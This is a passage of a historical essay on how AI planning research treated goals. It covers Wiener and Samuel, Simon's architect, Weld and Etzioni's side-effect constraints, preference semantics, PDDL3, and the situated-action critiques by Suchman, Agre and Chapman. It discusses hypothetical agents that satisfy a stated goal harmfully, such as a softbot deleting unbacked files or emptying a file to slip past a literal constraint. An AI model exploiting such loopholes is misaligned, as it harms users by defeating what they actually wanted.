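Agre's chapter is a memoir. He acknowledges that he had no method set in advance, that his picture of the field is retrospective, and that he was convinced AI was misguided before he understood why. The chapter is good evidence of how people talked at MIT while he was there, but it can't show what researchers elsewhere believed, and he doesn't report anyone saying that goals are easy to state.

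Agre's *Computation and Human Experience* makes the claim even harder to check. He uses "planning view" for the idea that people act by constructing and carrying out plans, and observes that few people are aware of having committed themselves to it. He may well be right, since people often adopt assumptions along with a vocabulary. But a researcher's denial would then not count against him, so better evidence has to come from what researchers did.

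Simplified test domains are also normal in science. Biologists breed fruit flies, and physics students slide blocks down frictionless planes. Agre himself grants that computer vision and robotics were in a poor state, and that puzzles let people begin work on reasoning without waiting for either. Even McDermott, after several pages of harsh criticism, said he had faith that other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

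Planning researchers did undo many of their simplifications. Graef and Georgievski list extensions of PDDL for numbers, actions that take time, uncertain effects, and preferences, which are conditions that a plan should satisfy if it can but may break. Preferences bear directly on goals, because they let a user say "I'd rather you didn't scratch the blocks" without ruling out every plan that scratches one. But, as with the safety constraints in the first version of PDDL, someone still has to realize that blocks might get scratched and write the preference down.

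## Did anyone at the time see that a stated goal could go wrong?

Before STRIPS existed, people outside planning saw that a stated goal could go wrong, and by the early 1990s some planning researchers were working on the problem. Little seems to connect the two groups. When planners wrote about harmful ways of carrying out an order, they drew on a 1942 science-fiction story and cited neither Norbert Wiener nor Herbert Simon, who had both raised the problem decades earlier.

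### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His main evidence was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

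In checkers this does no harm, because the rules settle who has won. Wiener then imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to write the rules for victory. If those rules did not match what people wanted for their country, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

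Wiener took the general form of the problem from fairy tales, in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works brings him that sum as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. In a planner's terms, the final state satisfies the goal condition that the father have £200, and the son's death is a side effect. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

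Wiener's warning depends on speed as well as wording, because he was writing about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before they finish. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock, because he learns too late that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The same bad instruction would not have bankrupted him if he had checked the warehouse every week. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote Wiener's sentence as an early version of the alignment problem, but they cut the clause about speed, so it reads more like a warning about goals alone than it was.

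Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program at IBM, answered in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, he argued, and barring a malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that it derives from those by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over.

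Samuel was right that the checkers program had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on a machine having one. The paw in the story can be as obedient as any computer. Samuel assumed that the intentions a person specifies are the ones the person has, which was the point in dispute. His "subsidiary intentions", called subgoals in planning, make the difficulty easier to see. A program can correctly follow rules its programmer wrote and still derive a subgoal that the programmer would be horrified to acknowledge as their own.

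The public argument was mostly about whether machines would put people out of work or come to dominate them. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, places Wiener's essay among the decade's fears of automation and nuclear war, when the number of general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing had risen from seven to 7,500 in ten years. Whether an obedient machine might carry out a badly stated wish was a narrower question, and nothing in the work on QA3 or STRIPS suggests that planners argued either side of it.

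### The architect's client

Planners had less excuse for missing Simon's work, since he had helped build the General Problem Solver and published in their own journal, *Artificial Intelligence*. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. One is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it, which is very nearly the checkability assumption. Another is a "problem space" that can represent the start, the goal and every state along the way, which is close to expressibility. Simon treated these characteristics as matters of degree and thought that few real problems had all six.

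His main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family or the number of rooms, and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. At this stage nobody has a test for whether a design is good. The architect discovers the requirements as the work goes on. On reaching the heating system, the architect recalls or looks up the indoor temperature it must maintain and the coldest weather to expect, and then has a well-structured problem to solve for the next hour or so. Work on another part of the house then introduces other requirements. Some of them conflict with earlier decisions, and the finished design may break a requirement that it once met and that everyone has since forgotten.

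Simon says large organisations work in much the same way, and quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords began with general wishes about speed, guns and armour. About fourteen departments then added their own requirements, and when these conflicted, the departments met to decide which to give up.

All this contradicts the separability assumption, since the architect and the navy find out part of what they want by working on the means. Simon also described how his own field dealt with the difficulty. The "standard posture" in AI, he wrote, was to study only the idealised problem and to leave the business of formulating it to informal discussion, outside both the theory and the programs. He considered this defensible and common in other sciences. So at least one founder of the field knew that researchers were taking goals as given, and said so in print while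 the blocks world was at its height. (He mentions Winograd's blocks in a footnote, as a case where the program's information is complete and accurate and the hard issue for a real robot never arises.)

Simon still defended the existing approach, though. He rejected the charge that all the real thinking happens before a problem reaches the program. He and Newell had argued that if it did, a person given several puzzles of one kind would find only the first difficult. He also saw no need for new concepts, because a program like GPS could work on the small problem at hand while a second mechanism retrieved further constraints from a large memory. He could also point to a program he was building with J. R. Hayes, which read simple puzzles in English and turned them into input for a GPS-like solver.

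The proposal suits requirements that someone already knows or has written down, such as heating standards. It helps less with requirements that only the client could supply, such as a dislike of cooking in view of the street, and not at all with those the client will discover only after moving in. It also gave planning researchers little reason to change their habits because, according to the proposal, their existing methods could be extended. Twenty-five years later, a PDDL problem file still contained the entire goal before the planning program started.

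### A pothole and a full disk

By the early 1990s some planning researchers were moving from the blocks world to computers that other people were using. At the University of Washington, Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld and their students built the Internet Softbot, a "software robot" that could send mail, search databases and manipulate files. It planned much as STRIPS did, but with a richer language. Users filled in a form, which the program translated into a goal in logic.

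In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) state that a request is "a clue or a hint" about what somebody wants, not a complete and correct specification of it. Their example is "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). There may be several Mitchells there, the memos may be confidential, or Mitchell may be out of town. The softbot looked up all the Mitchells at the university and asked the user to choose if it found more than one. It was also supposed to weigh the effort of searching against the nuisance of asking.

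Most of this effort went into identifying the objects a request referred to. The rest of what the user wanted still had to be written as a formula. The goal for the memos covers every budget memo whose text does not contain the word "draft". This is a fair stand-in for "the final version", but it would leave out a finished memo about the draft budget.

Etzioni and Weld added that a planner must do more than reliably reach its goal, because many plans may reach it, with different side effects. Their second paper that year, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), opens with two examples of this danger. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A softbot ordered to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape. The title refers to the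 first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbids a robot to injure a human being and takes precedence over the second law, which tells it to obey orders.

The paper, subtitled "a call to arms", keeps the usual assumptions of classical planning. To these it adds two kinds of standing instruction, which apply whatever the current goal is. Write W₀ for the state at the start, Wⱼ for the state after the j-th action and Wₙ for the last state. Then, for any condition C:

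- dont-disturb(C) requires that every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in W₁, W₂ and so on up to Wₙ.
- restore(C) requires that every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself demands the opposite.

| | dont-disturb | restore |
|---|---|---|
| When the condition must hold | After every action | When the plan ends |
| If it conflicts with the goal | The constraint wins, and the agent refuses the order | The goal wins |
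| Example | Never delete a file that is not on tape | Recompress any file uncompressed along the way |
| An agent that obeys is | "safe" | "tidy" |

Both instructions concern only changes from the state of the world when the order is given. If a user named Gore wants all his files kept private and one is already readable by everybody, the agent need not fix it, but it must not expose any others. An advantage of this reading is that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

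The pothole example shows why both kinds of constraint are needed. A dont-disturb constraint against obstructing the road would make the robot refuse the job, because it couldn't bring in a steamroller without blocking traffic. A restore constraint lets it block the road while it works, as long as it clears up afterwards.

### Four responses to a threat

The constraint on files reads

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

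For every f, that is, either f is on tape or f still exists as a file. Suppose that the softbot is trying to free disk space and considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a document. Before adding any action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each constraint and works out when the two would clash. Here the effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, so there is a clash if paper.tex is not on tape. It isn't. The planner has four possible responses:

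- *Disavow.* If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and may go into the plan. That would apply if paper.tex had already gone, but it exists.
- *Confront.* Some actions have an effect only under certain conditions, and the planner can make sure that those conditions don't hold. If a robot's gripper scratched blocks only when it was dirty, the planner could have it cleaned first. But "rm" deletes the file whatever the circumstances.
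- *Evade.* The constraint has two halves joined by "or", so the planner can let one become false if it makes the other true. It adds a new subgoal, that paper.tex be on tape, and copies the file before deleting it.
- *Refuse.* The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to free the space. If there is none, it turns down the user's request.

For paper.tex, then, the planner must either make a backup or refuse. Checking each action takes little computation, which grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The effect on the search is harder to predict, since ruling out actions leaves fewer plans to examine but may also force the planner to look much further for one that is allowed.

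The planner handles tidiness differently. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring any mess. It then goes through the plan, turns each broken restore constraint into an extra goal and tries to achieve as many of these as it can. The cleaning steps need checking too, because cleaning a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The method can fail if the planner chooses a step in the first phase that makes a permanent mess, because it does not go back to look for a cleaner one. Weld and Etzioni expected this to matter little in kitchens and on computers, where people have arranged things so that most actions are reversible.

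### Reasons and doubts

Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function, as economists would, which could rank a lost document against a full disk. They decided against it because of the computing it required. A planner with an ordinary goal can stop at the first plan that works, but one looking for the best plan may in the worst case have to examine them all. They accepted that their constraints could express less than a utility function. They did not argue that people would be unable to supply the numbers, so their paper is not evidence that planners thought preferences were hard to state.

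They acknowledged that they had not solved how to limit the use of resources that are meant to be used up. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the question, as they put it, is "How many?" Neither instruction sets a workable limit, since dont-disturb would forbid breaking any eggs and restore would require the agent to make the broken ones whole again. They considered telling the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least might again mean examining every plan.

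Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. A "vigilant" agent that followed this rule would have to stop users from hurting themselves, and Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find it extremely annoying. It might tidy up while somebody was still working, or neglect its orders and spend its time looking for dangers to prevent. They also asked whether the two instructions were the right way to represent harm. They thought the most important open question was how to drop the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that nothing else in the world changes.

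The paper clearly abandons the sufficiency assumption. In both of its opening cases, an agent fully achieves its goal and produces results that nobody wanted. The paper keeps the expressibility assumption, however, because someone still has to list in the planner's vocabulary what the agent must not disturb. The pothole robot's vocabulary must include both steamrollers and oil, because a constraint that keeps the road free of vehicles does not rule out an oil slick.

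Like goals, the constraints are formulas that can fail to capture their purpose. Read literally, the one about files protects the existence of paper.tex but not its contents. A softbot that could empty the file would free almost as much space as by deleting it, without violating the constraint. Or suppose that an old version was copied to tape in March and the author has been revising the document ever since. If the planner's description records only that paper.tex is on tape, the planner may delete months of work. The constraint also gives a worthless temporary file the same protection as a thesis, and no order can override it, however urgent.

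Weld and Etzioni make a slip of this kind in the paper itself. To show that contradictory-looking constraints do no harm, they give the example dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they take to mean that the agent must leave every instance of P as it is. But by their own definition it forbids nothing, because no instance of P is both true and false at the start. Two separate constraints, one for P(x) and one for ¬P(x), would have had the effect they intended.

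No experiment tested any of this. In July 1994, Etzioni and Weld called the safety ideas preliminary and "as yet unimplemented". Weld later served on the committee that drew up PDDL. Its short-lived safety constraints reused the file example but were checked only at the end of the plan, not at each step. Alignment researchers later returned to the problem of side effects and proposed penalties meant to work without a list of things to protect. In 2026, people still complain that agents break constraints nobody stated.

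### "Better, other things equal"

Three years before the call to arms, Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle asked a more basic question about what it means to have a goal. Their paper, *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), uses the hungry monkey example that Green and others had made famous. The monkey's goal is has-bananas, but outcomes that satisfy it also differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it got, whether they are any good and whether it slipped on a peel. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without them. If the goal is the only standard, a monkey that breaks its neck to get one green banana has still acted rationally.

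Their alternative starts from preferences, as decision theory does. Split each outcome into two parts, whether the goal g holds and everything else, which they call the residual r. Then g is a goal if, for every r for which both outcomes are possible,

(g, r) is at least as good as (not g, r)

Achieving a goal is never worse than failing to achieve it when all else is equal, but this doesn't settle cases where other things differ. Two plans can be compared by their goals only if they leave everything else the same, and then the better plan is the one that achieves every goal the other does and at least one more.

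A classical planner accepts any of the three arrangements that satisfy on(A,B), wherever C ends up. On Wellman and Doyle's reading, the goal does not justify accepting all three, because it does not rank outcomes that differ in C's position. The user may be indifferent to where C goes or may have a strong preference that nobody has recorded, but the sufficiency assumption treats whatever the goal leaves out as unimportant.

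The definition also excludes some goals that people would naturally state, such as "I am wearing a raincoat". Wearing a raincoat is better than going without one in the rain but worse in dry weather, so neither counts as a goal when the weather can vary. One can restrict the goal to rainy days or look for the wish behind it, which here is to stay dry. This is sound advice for anyone who has to write down a goal, although the formalism can't produce the deeper wish by itself. The result also depends on how outcomes are divided up, and Wellman and Doyle show that a sufficiently odd division makes wearing a raincoat a goal again.

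Planners also break goals into parts and work on each, as Sussman's program did with its towers. Wellman and Doyle prove that part of a goal is not necessarily a goal itself. Someone may want g and h together but have no use for g alone, or may even dislike the side effects of g.

When goals are read this cautiously, they hardly ever settle what to do on their own. Wellman and Doyle acknowledge this and conclude that someone has to add information about how strong the preferences are and how they interact. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) then looked for a language in which people could state such preferences about whole classes of outcomes. (*Ceteris paribus* is Latin for "other things being equal".) Their work gives up sufficiency more thoroughly than Weld and Etzioni's does, since it drops the presumption that anything left unmentioned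 is acceptable. It still relies on expressibility, because the preferences have to refer to features that somebody has chosen to represent.

### Goals at a price

An ordinary planner either achieves the whole goal or reports failure. That is awkward for a planetary rover whose scientists want pictures of twenty rocks when the battery will last for twelve. In the early 2000s planning researchers began to let a planner drop some of its goals, under the name of partial-satisfaction or oversubscription planning. In a common version, each goal has a value and each action has a cost, and the planner looks for the largest difference between the two:

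net benefit = value of the goals achieved − cost of the actions

In the earlier starting state, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. In this example, on(A,B) is worth 5, on(B,C) is worth 1, and each move subtracts 2.

| Plan | Goals achieved | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B onto C | on(B,C) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C to the table, A onto B | on(A,B) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
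| C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | both | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The planner puts A on B and leaves the goal on(B,C) unmet, although it could have achieved both. If each move cost 3 instead, its best plan would be to do nothing.

This loosens separability. In a classical planner, the goal stays the same however laborious the plan is, whereas here the means help determine which goals are worth pursuing, as when someone decides against a new kitchen after seeing the price. But the values are still fixed from the start, and Simon's architect would want to revise those too. Sufficiency barely changes, because a scratch on block A still doesn't count against a plan until somebody assigns it a penalty.

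PDDL3, the version of the language for the 2006 planning competition, made preferences part of the standard notation. A goal could now look like this:

```
(:goal (and (on A B)
            (preference clean (not (scratched A)))
            (preference c-low (on C Table))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 5 (is-violated clean))
                     (* 1 (is-violated c-low))))
```

The planner must put A on B. It also incurs a penalty of 5 if it scratches A and 1 if it doesn't leave C on the table. Such a goal can rank outcomes that on(A,B) alone treats as equally good, so it relaxes the assumption that achieving on(A,B) is enough, but only for the features the writer thinks to include.

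PDDL3 also let users set conditions on the course of a plan, not just its end. They can require, for instance, that C never sit on B, or that the robot visit the charger before it finishes. These conditions relax the other half of separability, the idea that one can state a goal apart from the means, because the goal now includes some of the means. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb had done something similar for a narrower purpose.

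With every one of these repairs, a program can still check a finished plan and add up any penalties without asking anybody. But the user has to supply more. For on(A,B), the user only had to know which block should be on top. The new goal also needs the weights 5 and 1, and the planner will apply them exactly. It will accept four failures of weight 1 to avoid one scratch, and it will treat five such failures as equal to one scratch.

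## What did the situated-action critics object to, and did it reach goals?

Preferences and penalties gave planners more to aim for, but they did not change the basic arrangement, in which somebody states a goal, a program works out the steps, and a robot or a person carries them out. In the mid-1980s, a small group of critics objected to the second part, working out the steps. They argued that people act by responding to circumstances as they arise, and that a plan is only one of the resources they use in doing so. This view became known as situated action. The debate that followed was mostly about plans, so we have to infer the critics' views on goals from scattered remarks and from the programs they built.

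### The photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, opens *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) by comparing two navigators, an example taken from an article by Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course in advance and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, sets off towards an island and adjusts to the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all purposeful action, however carefully planned, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. On this view the plan is no longer important, but the goal still is, since the Trukese navigator chose the island before he left.

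Suchman's evidence came from a large photocopier with an "expert help system" on a video display. Users answered questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan and displayed its instructions one screen at a time, on the assumption that anyone following the instructions was following the plan. It could register only certain changes in the copier, such as a cover closing, a document in a tray or a choice on the screen. After each change, it worked backwards from the last step until it found an unmet requirement, then displayed the instruction for that step. STRIPS had searched backwards from its goal in much the same way, and Suchman thanks Richard Fikes, who co-developed STRIPS, among others, for helpful discussions.

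Suchman lists the reasons to expect such a design to work. People come to a copier with a practical purpose, the machine's functions limit what that purpose can be, the steps have a partly fixed order, and the designer can specify what counts as doing each step properly. These reasons come close to the expressibility and checkability assumptions. They are quite reasonable for a photocopier, and few office tasks are closer to the blocks world.

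She videotaped people using the machine for the first time. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because people working together tell each other what they think is going on. She then set out each session in four columns: the users' words and actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what it displayed, and the designer's reason for displaying it.

In one session, two users wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make these only from loose pages, so they first had to copy the document page by page to make an unbound master. They did so and ran the job, but the pages came out in the wrong order. They tried again with the master already made. They left the job description as it was, because they were still copying a bound document, and waited for the start button to appear. One of them expected the machine to carry on "after it realizes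 that we've done all that".

| What the users did | What the machine registered | What it displayed next |
|---|---|---|
| Left the original as "bound" and waited | A job with a bound original | How to lift the lid and copy a bound document |
| Went back to the job questions, changed nothing and continued | The same job | The same instruction |
| Lifted the lid and shut it again, hoping the step would count as done | Lid open, then lid closed | How to place the document, then how to lift the lid |
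| Changed "bound" to "not bound" | A job with loose pages | Instructions for the new job |

(The trick with the lid nearly worked. Suchman notes that it would have succeeded if they had also opened and closed a smaller cover underneath.)

In her account, any intention people state is part of a larger purpose and contains smaller ones. "Copies of a bound document" still described what the two users were doing overall, but no longer what they were doing at that moment. A planning researcher might reply that the users' goal had not changed. They wanted two-sided copies before and after, and "bound" described a starting state that no longer held. If the program had been able to record that a master existed, it would have skipped the first half of the job. That seems right, so the breakdown is better evidence of a gap in the machine's description of the world than of a badly stated goal.

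Another session is harder to explain in that way. Two users wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. The instruction was to load all the pages at once, but they loaded only the first, as they would have on an older copier. The sensor could detect something in the tray but not whether all the pages were there. The machine made four copies of page one and displayed a message that the copies were ready. One user asked whether it had made four of the first page, looked at the display, and took the message as a yes. She then put in page two while the machine was still waiting for her to remove the original. The condition the program checked was true, but the job was not done. Neither the users nor the machine had any sign of trouble until later, when the cause was hard to work out.

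Suchman concludes that plans are appropriately vague, because the details of an action have to depend on circumstances that nobody can foresee. A plan helps people think about what to do and explain it afterwards, but it doesn't determine what they do. *Plans and Situated Actions* supports this with both the tapes and sociological theory, since the tapes alone are not enough to support it. They show only beginners using one machine, and she chose tasks that had already given new users trouble, so they can't show how often the help system failed. She did not reject planning. Suchman (2006), in *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices*, treats it as an activity like any other and recommends studying how people make plans, use them and argue about them.

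### Which block is A?

Suchman introduced Agre and David Chapman, a fellow doctoral student at MIT, to the branch of sociology behind her study. Agre had some difficulty with it because he had absorbed AI's taste for formal definitions so thoroughly that he couldn't read nontechnical fields at more than a popular level, as he recalls in a passage quoted by Malik and Malik (2022) in *Technology Ethics in Action*.

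In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) give four objections to the idea that a plan is like a computer program. On that view, a clever planner writes the plan and a simple "executive" carries it out step by step, without reasoning about the plan's purpose.

- *Construction.* Writing such a plan amounts to automatic programming, and Chapman had proved some discouraging results about how much computing it requires. These get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic.
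- *Surprise.* Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside it. A planner can prepare for the closed door with a conditional step, but a huge range of things might turn out to be opportunities, and a simple executive would walk past the pen.
- *Detail.* An executive that can't think needs everything spelled out. The planner can use ready-made subplans to keep the plan short, but somebody then has to write subplans that work whatever the circumstances.
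- *Reference.* The plan consists of symbols, and the executive has to connect them with the things in front of it.

By 1988 many planning researchers were working on how to handle surprises, usually by having the executive return control to the planner when something went wrong. Agre and Chapman compare this to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction. The objection about reference had received much less attention, and it is the one that bears on goals, since Agre and Chapman illustrate it with a goal condition, ON(A,B).

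To make ON(A,B) true in a room, a robot must know which objects A and B stand for. If a planner simply accepts these symbols, somebody else has to identify the objects. Not every object has a bar code, and Agre and Chapman point out that it often takes work to tell apart blocks on tables, luggage in airports, cars in parking lots or turns on highways, and that any piece of knowledge might help to settle which one you want.

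The robot has to recognise which object its program calls A, and somebody has to make sure that A is the object the person meant. Better cameras would help only with the first task. A porter with perfect eyesight can still put the wrong black suitcase on the trolley, and ON(A,B) is then true of the suitcase the porter had in mind. Planning researchers had some ways to deal with this. A STRIPS goal could specify "some box" without naming one, and the softbot of the 1990s would ask its user which Mitchell should get the memos, though it did so before there was a finished formula to plan for.

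Agre and Chapman propose instead that a plan is like directions one person gives another. Three people who did not know the area found their way from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway using a single sentence of directions. It mentioned Essex Street, which had no sign at that corner, and told them to "take the first right", which did not mean the driveway or the entrance to a parking lot. The directions could be short because the people using them would see the streets and use common sense.

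### A penguin and 45 blocks

Agre and Chapman had also written Pengi, a program that did without plans. It plays Pengo, a commercial video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A cube slides in a straight line, so it can only hit a bee in its own row or column. In one situation they describe, no cube is lined up with the bee. The penguin can still attack in four moves: go to the left of a cube, kick it against another cube that stops it in the bee's column, go round to the top of the kicked cube, and kick it down at the bee.

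A planner would work out all four moves in advance, and its executive would make the last kick because that was step four. Pengi makes the same kick because its visual system has found a cube next to the penguin and in line with a bee, with nothing between the cube and the bee. It has no record of being at the end of a sequence, and if the bee wanders off after the second move, it has no plan to repair.

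Pengi also describes the world differently. A conventional program might label two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and always use the same label for the same bee. Pengi uses descriptions such as "the bee I am chasing", which may apply to different bees at different moments, depending on where the penguin is and what it is doing. This deals with part of the reference problem, because Pengi doesn't need to find out which bee is BEE-34. The description also includes a purpose, since a program that wasn't chasing anything would have no use for "the bee I am chasing".

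The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg questioned whether this kind of approach could work for larger problems. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) summarises his argument to answer it. Ginsberg criticised the "universal plan", which specifies in advance what to do in every situation. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ possible readings, and a complete table needs an entry for each. Ten sensors require about a thousand entries, and 100 require more than 10³⁰, which is too many to fit in anyone's head. Ginsberg thought that Pengi was an approximate universal plan, with correct entries for most situations instead of all of them.

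Chapman replied that by the same reasoning vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions from readings to actions, but real tasks have a structure that a much smaller circuit can exploit. Pengi also keeps some information in its visual system from one moment to the next, so it may act differently on identical readings, which a fixed table can't do.

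Ginsberg had suggested a test case, which was to stack lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead for a slightly more general task, copying whatever stack is furthest to the right. In his example there are 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Its central part is a circuit of 152 logic gates, and it has no model of the world. It does have five markers, which work like fingers held on points in the picture:

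1. Put a marker on any block, move it down to the table and back up one block, and then jump to the right until there is nothing further. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find another block with the same letter.
3. If anything is on top of that block, move the top item to the table, and repeat until the block is clear.
4. Put the block on the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block. If it is in empty space, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

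Blockhead never works out which of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements it is looking at, because most of the differences between them don't matter to the next move. This convincingly answers the counting argument, at least for tasks with as much structure as this one, but it doesn't help with reference. Blockhead's vision is simulated, and Chapman acknowledges that it reads the blocks-world data directly instead of analysing an image. Every block also has a letter on it, similar to the bar codes that he and Agre had joked about.

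### An argument about symbols

In the best-known reply, *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon deny that there was a choice to make between situated action and the symbolic approach. They define a symbol as a pattern that can stand for something, whether or not anyone is conscious of it or could put it into words. By this definition, a driver who sees the road curve left and turns the wheel is using one symbol for the curve and another for the turn. The programs that people usually cited as examples of situated action were therefore thoroughly symbolic. "The bee I am chasing" would presumably be a symbol too. Vera and Simon also doubted that programs with so little planning and representation could be extended to complex tasks.

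Vera and Simon defended plans by disputing Suchman's canoeing example. In the 1987 book based on her study, Suchman had written that someone about to run a set of rapids may plan a course, but abandons the plan in the water and relies on skill. Vera and Simon answered that experienced canoeists would find this very strange, and that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. They argued that most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information, rather than fixed sequences, and that a good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering from mistakes.

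Vera and Simon defend plans in a wide sense that includes strategies that take account of circumstances at every step. A plan of this kind seems little different from what Suchman calls a resource. Her criticism applies to the narrower sense used in classical planning, where a plan is a fixed sequence of actions.

Vera and Simon's article drew several responses in the same volume of *Cognitive Science*, including Agre's *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993) and Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of a category error. He rejected the hypothesis that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols that people write down and read, and whose meaning they argue about. *Situated cognition*, a later philosophical assessment, grants that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents'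 claims but finds that they overlooked an important interpretation of those claims. It adds that the whole debate depends on puzzles familiar from the history of philosophy and psychology.

Very little of this debate concerned goals. Even if Vera and Simon are right that "the bee I am chasing" is a symbol, it isn't a goal that anybody stated, and calling it a symbol doesn't settle who decided that the penguin should chase bees.

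Agre had drawn on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who described how people deal with tools they are absorbed in using. Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, argues that this part of the project reached a dead end because human existence, on Heidegger's account, is open, and a programmer can capture it only by turning it into a mechanism. Masis credits Agre with exposing philosophical commitments that AI researchers did not know they had, and regards that as a more lasting achievement than Pengi. The program itself shows a similar limit, since Pengi can change which bee it is chasing but can't acquire a goal unrelated to bees.

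### What was left of the goal

Suchman does discuss goals directly in one passage. She says people often don't know in advance, at least not in any detail, what outcome they want. They come across one they like, and only then identify it as the goal they were pursuing "all along". For example, someone who goes into a bookshop to get out of the rain may leave with a book and sincerely believe they had been looking for it for months. If goals are often like this, the separability assumption fails more badly than it did for Simon's architect, whose client at least knew from the start that they wanted a house.

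She also borrows from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's account of Heidegger, according to which people notice that their use of a tool is a goal-oriented activity mainly when something goes wrong. If an observer asks for their goal while all is well, they may therefore make one up to answer the question.

But *Plans and Situated Actions* also contains goals that are fixed beforehand, such as the navigator's island and a shopping list that Suchman takes from the philosopher John Searle. The items on it are beans, butter, bacon and bread. The list doesn't describe which aisle to visit first or how to choose between brands. Suchman remarks that it only specifies how the shopping is to turn out, which is a fair description of a goal condition. A shopper who brings home pork chops instead of bacon has made a mistake, and crossing out "bacon" afterwards won't correct it. So her account gives good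 reason to doubt that people always have a definite goal before they act, but it gives no reason to think that they never do.

Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU, had also become a critic by this time. In a 1986 book with Fernando Flores, quoted by Vera and Simon, he complained that theories of decision-making take a well-defined space of alternatives for granted. A manager faces a situation, and an observer divides it into distinct options. A programmer has to make this division in advance, and so imposes their own understanding on the situation. This is an attack on expressibility, since it concerns where the vocabulary for stating alternatives, and presumably goals, comes from. Vera and Simon called the complaint a misrepresentation and cited Simon's 1973 paper, among other work, to show that a program can revise its description of a problem as it works. This answers the charge that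 the space is fixed. It is a weaker answer to whose understanding the program starts with, because the system proposed in 1973 relied on requirements that somebody had already put into its memory.

The best evidence against checkability came from video games. Agre and Chapman taped pairs of experienced players fighting monsters together in a maze. One player would call out "Turn left!" and the other usually didn't, at least not immediately. There might be no opening yet, or a monster behind a door on the right that had to be dealt with first. Sometimes the only possible turn was to the right, and the player took it without comment, assuming the partner had misspoken. In another case, a player was told not to go below a certain line on the screen. Later both players went below it, though no one had withdrawn the instruction, because they both understood that it was time to do so.

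People watching the tapes generally agreed that the players had carried out the instructions. A program that tested for a left turn would have marked many of them as failures, and it would have passed a player who turned left straight into a wall. In these cases, deciding whether somebody has done what was asked means judging what the speaker wanted, and two people can do this quickly only because they see the same screen and know the game equally well. The tapes show only that some instructions work this way. The players' larger goal, to stay alive and kill the monsters, was as easy to check as on(A,B).

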